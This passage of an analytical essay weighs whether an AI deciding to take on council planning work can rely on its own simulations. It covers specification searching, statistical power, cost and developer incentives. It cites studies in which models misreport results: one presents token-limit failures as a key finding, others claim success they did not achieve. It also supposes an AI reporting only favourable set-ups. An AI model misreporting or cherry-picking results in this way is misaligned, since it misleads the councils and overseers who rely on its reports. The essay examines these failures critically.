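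An AI that runs a simulation for each task must make many small choices, such as how long to simulate and how to describe the residents. Suppose a delegation has no effect, but the AI tries 20 independent set-ups and reports any that shows a benefit of at least two standard errors. It has about a 37% chance of finding at least one. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the AI treats unwelcome results as errors in the set-up and welcome ones as findings. The council can also influence the result by describing its officers as more experienced than they are.

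Separate simulations would also undermine a common policy. With eight runs in each arm, the test detects a real harm of one point only about half the time. If every copy ran its own simulation and declined when the test detected harm, about half would decline and half would accept, despite having the same question and the same model. A million simulations would cost $19 billion, while a single larger one could answer the question for everybody.

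A model that the AI writes itself could fit the request much better, because it could include the council's own appeal procedure and leave out everything irrelevant. But the AI would also choose which causes to model. If it omitted the fact that new officers learn from experienced ones, no number of runs would reveal the loss, and a council officer reading the code might not notice.

Recent tests cast doubt on whether current models have the judgment for this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six models did on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and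 struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in an AI that has to check its own model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of these tests that could easily occur in a social simulation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the council's case, an AI could mistake simulated residents who ran out of tokens for residents who chose not to appeal.

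The evidence is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, though they mostly fail to choose better questions. An AI might therefore design a study well if people decided which effects it should look for. But when Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a new training technique, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement produced by a human-designed method. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI will claim to have succeeded anyway. Researchers can check that claim against a training technique's score, but a council would have no such score for a model of its planning department.

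Simulation results prepared in advance are most useful for the policy-level question, because the answer is the same for every copy of the AI. If a developer spent $1 million studying AI-drafted planning decisions, the study would cost $1 per request over a million requests. The developer could afford to vary the assumptions, compare several models and pay outsiders to repeat the work. It also knows roughly how many such requests its AI receives, while a single copy or council doesn't.

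The developer also earns money when its AI accepts tasks, so it has a reason to choose assumptions under which delegation looks harmless. Publishing the model and its inputs before running it would make this harder. The results can also go out of date as rivals enter the market or councils change how they train officers, so the developer would have to repeat the work.

The outcome then depends on how each request is classified. The developer might find that AI can safely do routine checks but shouldn't make discretionary judgments. A council in a hurry could describe its judgments as checks, and the AI would then apply a sound finding about checks to a request for judgment.
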